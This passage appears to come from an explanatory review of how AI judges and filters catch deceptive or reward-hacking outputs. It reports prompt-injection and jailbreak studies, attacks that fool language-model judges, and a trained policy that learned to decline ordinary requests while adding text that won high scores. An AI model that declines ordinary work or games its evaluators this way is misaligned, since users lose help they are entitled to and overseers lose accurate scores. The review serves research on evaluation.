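When the detector is a deep network, nobody knows how to search the whole range in a reasonable time, so the construction doesn't give a practical classifier. Efficient detection could therefore still be easier than efficient classification. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation, and his construction needs no extra data.

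He used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One CIFAR-10 detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% against alterations of length 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at length 1.45, when the best classifier at the time reached 30%. Most of the developers had tested only fixed attacks, not attacks designed to evade their detector, and stronger attacks later broke many of these defences. For defences with mathematically proven robustness, the figures matched the theorem closely, with 37% for a detector at 8/255 and 39% for a classifier at 4/255.

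The trade-off with clean accuracy carries over as well. In the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the 19% ceiling on robust accuracy for a classifier with 99% clean accuracy also applies to a detector, if the attacker can change each input by 0.12 instead of 0.06. (Tramèr's text halves the radius at this point, but his theorem implies doubling it.)

The proof needs a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The number of edits between two texts is such a measure, so an evaluator that caught every attack of up to ten edits would imply that a slow evaluator could withstand attacks of up to five. But a policy does not have to stay close to any original answer, so the theorem sets no limit on how well an evaluator could detect a policy's deceptive answers.

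### What a filter removes

A filter can seem harmless and still do damage. In an invented example, a language model writes 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are excellent, 940 are acceptable and 50 are deceptive, and a filter rejects some of each kind.

| Outputs | Number | Share rejected | Average number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Acceptable | 940 | 4% | 902.4 |
| Deceptive | 50 | 90% | 5 |

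The filter accepts 91% of outputs and reduces the share of deceptive ones from 5% to about 0.5%. It rejects 42.6 of the 950 sound outputs, a false-rejection rate of 4.5%. But it rejects half of the excellent outputs, which are too few to affect the average.

The loss matters more under selection. Suppose a system draws 64 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose also that any deceptive output that passes the filter outscores every sound one, and that the evaluator ranks the sound ones correctly. The system then returns an excellent output if no deceptive output survives and at least one excellent one does, which has probability

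$$0.995^{64} - 0.990^{64} \approx 0.20.$$

Without the filter, the probability is under 2%, because nearly every set of 64 contains a deceptive output. The filter is clearly worth having, but the probability would be 34% if it rejected excellent outputs only as often as acceptable ones.

In policy training, the developer also has to decide what reward a rejected output earns. If excellent outputs score 1, acceptable ones 0.8 and rejected ones 0, and the filter rejects half of the excellent outputs but only about 4% of the acceptable ones, an excellent output earns 0.5 on average and an acceptable one 0.77. The policy then learns to produce acceptable outputs instead of excellent ones. Leaving rejected outputs out of training fixes this but removes the penalty for deception, because training would ignore the 90% of deceptive outputs that are rejected and reward the 10% that are accepted.

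### Do excellent outputs look suspicious?

Many filters measure how unfamiliar an output is, and an evaluator has seen few excellent outputs in training. These filters could therefore reject excellent outputs more often than acceptable ones, though this may not happen with a real filter.

Deceptive answers tend to look unusual. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that answers exploiting a reward model's errors consistently appeared as outliers in the internal signals of the paper's own reward model. GPT-4 identified these answers by checking for common exploits, so the finding may not extend to new exploits.

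Disagreement between reward models is another sign that an answer is unfamiliar to them. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models that differed only in their random seed, and used a larger reward model to measure true quality. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for answers from their attacking policy. They conclude that high disagreement helps to find attacks, but that penalising disagreement throughout policy training may mostly add noise.

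The second correlation provides little evidence about excellent answers. The attacking policy was optimised to produce answers that the second reward model scored very low. Among these answers, greater disagreement mostly reflects a lower score from that model, and that score is itself a guide to quality. The policy had no incentive to produce excellent answers that only one of the models scored highly. Bukharin and colleagues assume that answers far from the training data are probably poor.

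In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested a penalty on unfamiliar answers. They trained a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal signals on typical answers to school mathematics questions (GSM8K). The network's error on a new answer measures how unfamiliar that answer is, and they subtracted a multiple of this error from the reward. They selected the highest-scoring of up to 512 answers to each question from GSM8K, the harder MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. The table shows the percentage of selected answers that were correct, both at 512 samples and at the number of samples that gave the highest percentage.

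| Selection by | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best | MATH-500, 512 | BigBench-Hard, best | BigBench-Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On the two harder collections, choosing the most familiar answer without using the reward model worked best. This is evidence against the worry, at least for questions with a single right answer and a weak reward model. Part of the gain probably comes from the format of the answers. In one published case, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 answers was wrong and lacked the required final line, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. All correct answers also score the same on these tasks, so the results cannot show what happens to an answer that is better than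 just correct.

Yu and colleagues also give some support to the worry. They criticise an earlier method that keeps the selected answers close to the starting model's usual ones, because it blocks better answers that are slightly unusual.

Rejection should reduce performance on ordinary inputs less if a detector recognises the exploit itself. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a fixed penalty each time a policy used a loophole kept exploitation below 20% and preserved performance on the legitimate task. But applying the penalty required knowing whether the policy had used the loophole, which developers often do not know.

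### Strict thresholds and judges that abstain

An early experiment found that a very strict filter had almost no effect on average quality. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had a language model continue short story excerpts by one sentence, and trained a classifier to reject any sentence in which a character was injured. They rejected a sentence if the classifier's score for injury exceeded about 0.2%. At that threshold, the classifier missed two or three of 2,447 injurious sentences and rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones.

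When the filter rejected a sentence, the system generated another. People preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones between 49.2% and 49.6% of the time, where 50% means no difference. Adversarial training roughly doubled the time people needed to find a sentence that fooled the classifier, from 20 to 44 minutes when they had no special tools, and barely changed the false-rejection rate.

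However, the comparison could not have detected a loss of the best sentences. If 1% of sentences were excellent and won every comparison, a filter that removed them all would lower the preference rate only from 50% to 49.5%, which is within the margin of error of about 0.7 points. Ziegler and colleagues had also chosen the threshold to keep the loss of average quality small.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) lets a language-model judge abstain when its confidence falls below a statistically set threshold. A cheap judge sees each comparison first, and the system passes the comparison to a stronger judge if the cheap one is not confident. On a set of comparisons where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the system guaranteed more than 80% agreement while judging almost 80% of the comparisons.

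Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, apply the idea to factual questions, where the judge must decide whether an answer is correct without seeing the right one. They run the judge on questions with known answers, count its errors among the verdicts that pass a given confidence threshold, and calculate from this an upper limit on the true error rate. They choose the thresholds that accept the most verdicts while keeping that limit below a target. Such limits need a fair amount of data. Even with no errors, it takes 59 accepted verdicts to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5%, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05.

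If the judge is not confident enough, it searches the web and tries again. It abstains if its confidence on the second attempt is below a separate threshold. The table shows coverage for the Qwen3-14B judge on answers from a weaker model (Qwen3-8B) and a stronger one (Llama-3.1-70B).

| Question set | 10% error target, weaker model | 10% error target, stronger model | 20% error target, weaker model | 20% error target, stronger model |
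|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 5% | 5% | 81% | 51% |
| PopQA | 89% | 4% | 100% | 77% |
| HotpotQA | 26% | 7% | 86% | 53% |

This judge never gave verdicts on a larger share of the stronger model's answers than of the weaker model's, and the share was often far smaller. Badshah and colleagues suggest that the stronger model's answers are more varied and take more knowledge to check. The smallest judge showed the opposite pattern on some question sets, and the figures do not separate correct answers from wrong ones. Still, they show that a rule for keeping errors low can leave more of a better model's answers without a verdict.

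Error rates stayed at or below the target in every setting that Badshah and colleagues tested. The guarantee holds when thresholds are fixed in advance and new answers come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Training a policy changes that distribution at every step, so a threshold set at the start may fail later.

Searching the web restored much of the coverage. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers to Natural Questions at the 20% target, search raised coverage from 7% to 82%. However, the search results made the judge less certain in 14% to 29% of cases.

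A second, slower evaluation could also help in the invented example. The filter rejects about 88 outputs, so re-evaluating only those would take little extra computation. Suppose this restores 80% of the rejected sound outputs and 10% of the deceptive ones. Nine excellent outputs then pass instead of five, but so do 9.5 deceptive ones, and the chance that best-of-64 selection returns an excellent output rises only from 20% to 24%. If the slower evaluation restored only 2% of the deceptive outputs, the chance would be 30%. A second evaluation therefore helps much more if the extra computation also makes the evaluator better at detecting deceptive outputs.

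### More reasoning and resistance to attack

Extra computation can make models harder to fool, without adversarial training. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They let the models reason for longer and measured how often attacks succeeded. The tasks included arithmetic, with text inserted in the prompt to change the answer, and answering questions from web pages that contained planted instructions. On tasks like these, where the correct behaviour is unambiguous, the attack success rate usually fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

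Forty people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. Attacks that had worked at one level succeeded 36% of the time when tried at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

Longer reasoning generally improves performance on ordinary inputs too. In a test on images, more reasoning raised accuracy on both attacked pictures and the originals. Longer reasoning doesn't change the model's weights, so the model keeps useful features that adversarial training might remove.

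More reasoning did not help when the rules were ambiguous. Attackers kept finding requests that were close to forbidden but did not clearly break a rule. Evaluating essays or research plans involves similar ambiguity, because no precise rule defines a good essay or plan. Zaremba and colleagues also found that an attacker can sometimes persuade a model to reason less, which makes it easier to fool, although a developer can monitor for unusually short reasoning.

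Wu, Xiang and colleagues found similar results with open models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025). When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words), one model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 75% of planted instructions, up from 35%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. Longer reasoning also gave attackers more to exploit when they could read it, so an evaluator's reasoning is safer if it is hidden from them.

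*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already robust, so it does not replace robust training.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Those experiments tested models that answer questions or follow instructions. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen3 models as judges on RewardBench, with and without reasoning. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the largest model tested, which has four billion parameters.

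| Method | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdict | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| Immediate verdict with a rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 |
| Reasoning first | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

Reasoning took between 1.5 and 2.5 times as much computation. It helped greatly on Chat Hard, where the differences between answers are often subtle, but a rubric worked better on Safety. Reasoning also made verdicts more consistent when Jayarao and colleagues added misleading cues. It raised consistency from 73.9% to 83.5% when they lengthened the worse answer, and from 83.4% to 91.3% when they swapped the order of the answers. In these tests, reasoning improved both the ranking of similar answers and resistance to irrelevant cues. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below chance on Chat Hard even with reasoning.

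Longer reasoning can make a model less accurate. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that a model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), longer reasoning began to hurt at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. These studies did not test judges, but a developer who lets a judge reason for much longer should check for the same decline.

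Reasoning also cannot supply missing facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that one model's accuracy barely changed when it used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens. For a judge that has to check facts, Badshah and colleagues' web search is probably a better use of computation.

Evidence on judges under deliberate attack is mixed. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gave judges the correct answer and tested them on responses designed to win undeserved approval. Having the judge reason and then taking a majority vote of five verdicts reduced wrong approvals for most models on general reasoning questions, but the overall effect depended heavily on the model and the subject.

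A policy in training tests a judge much harder than a fixed set of attacks does. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict its scores. An eight-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the large model, where 100 is perfect, rose from 79.9 with an average of 43 tokens of reasoning to 86.0 with 200 tokens and 89.3 with 982.

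Policies trained with non-reasoning judges showed the usual over-optimisation. A rubric raised the agreement of a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge to 89.7, slightly above the best reasoning judge's, but policies still exploited it.

Policies trained with the reasoning judges earned high scores from both the training judge and the large model that served as the standard of quality, but longer evaluation had not solved the problem. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one policy, which had eight billion parameters and was much smaller than the standard model. It had learned to decline ordinary requests and add text that led both models to score the refusals highly. All of the more than 100 outputs they inspected followed this pattern.

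The pattern also misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which ranked the policy above Gemini 2.5. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions to gpt-oss-120b several times, adding rules against this pattern, but the model still gave the outputs high scores.
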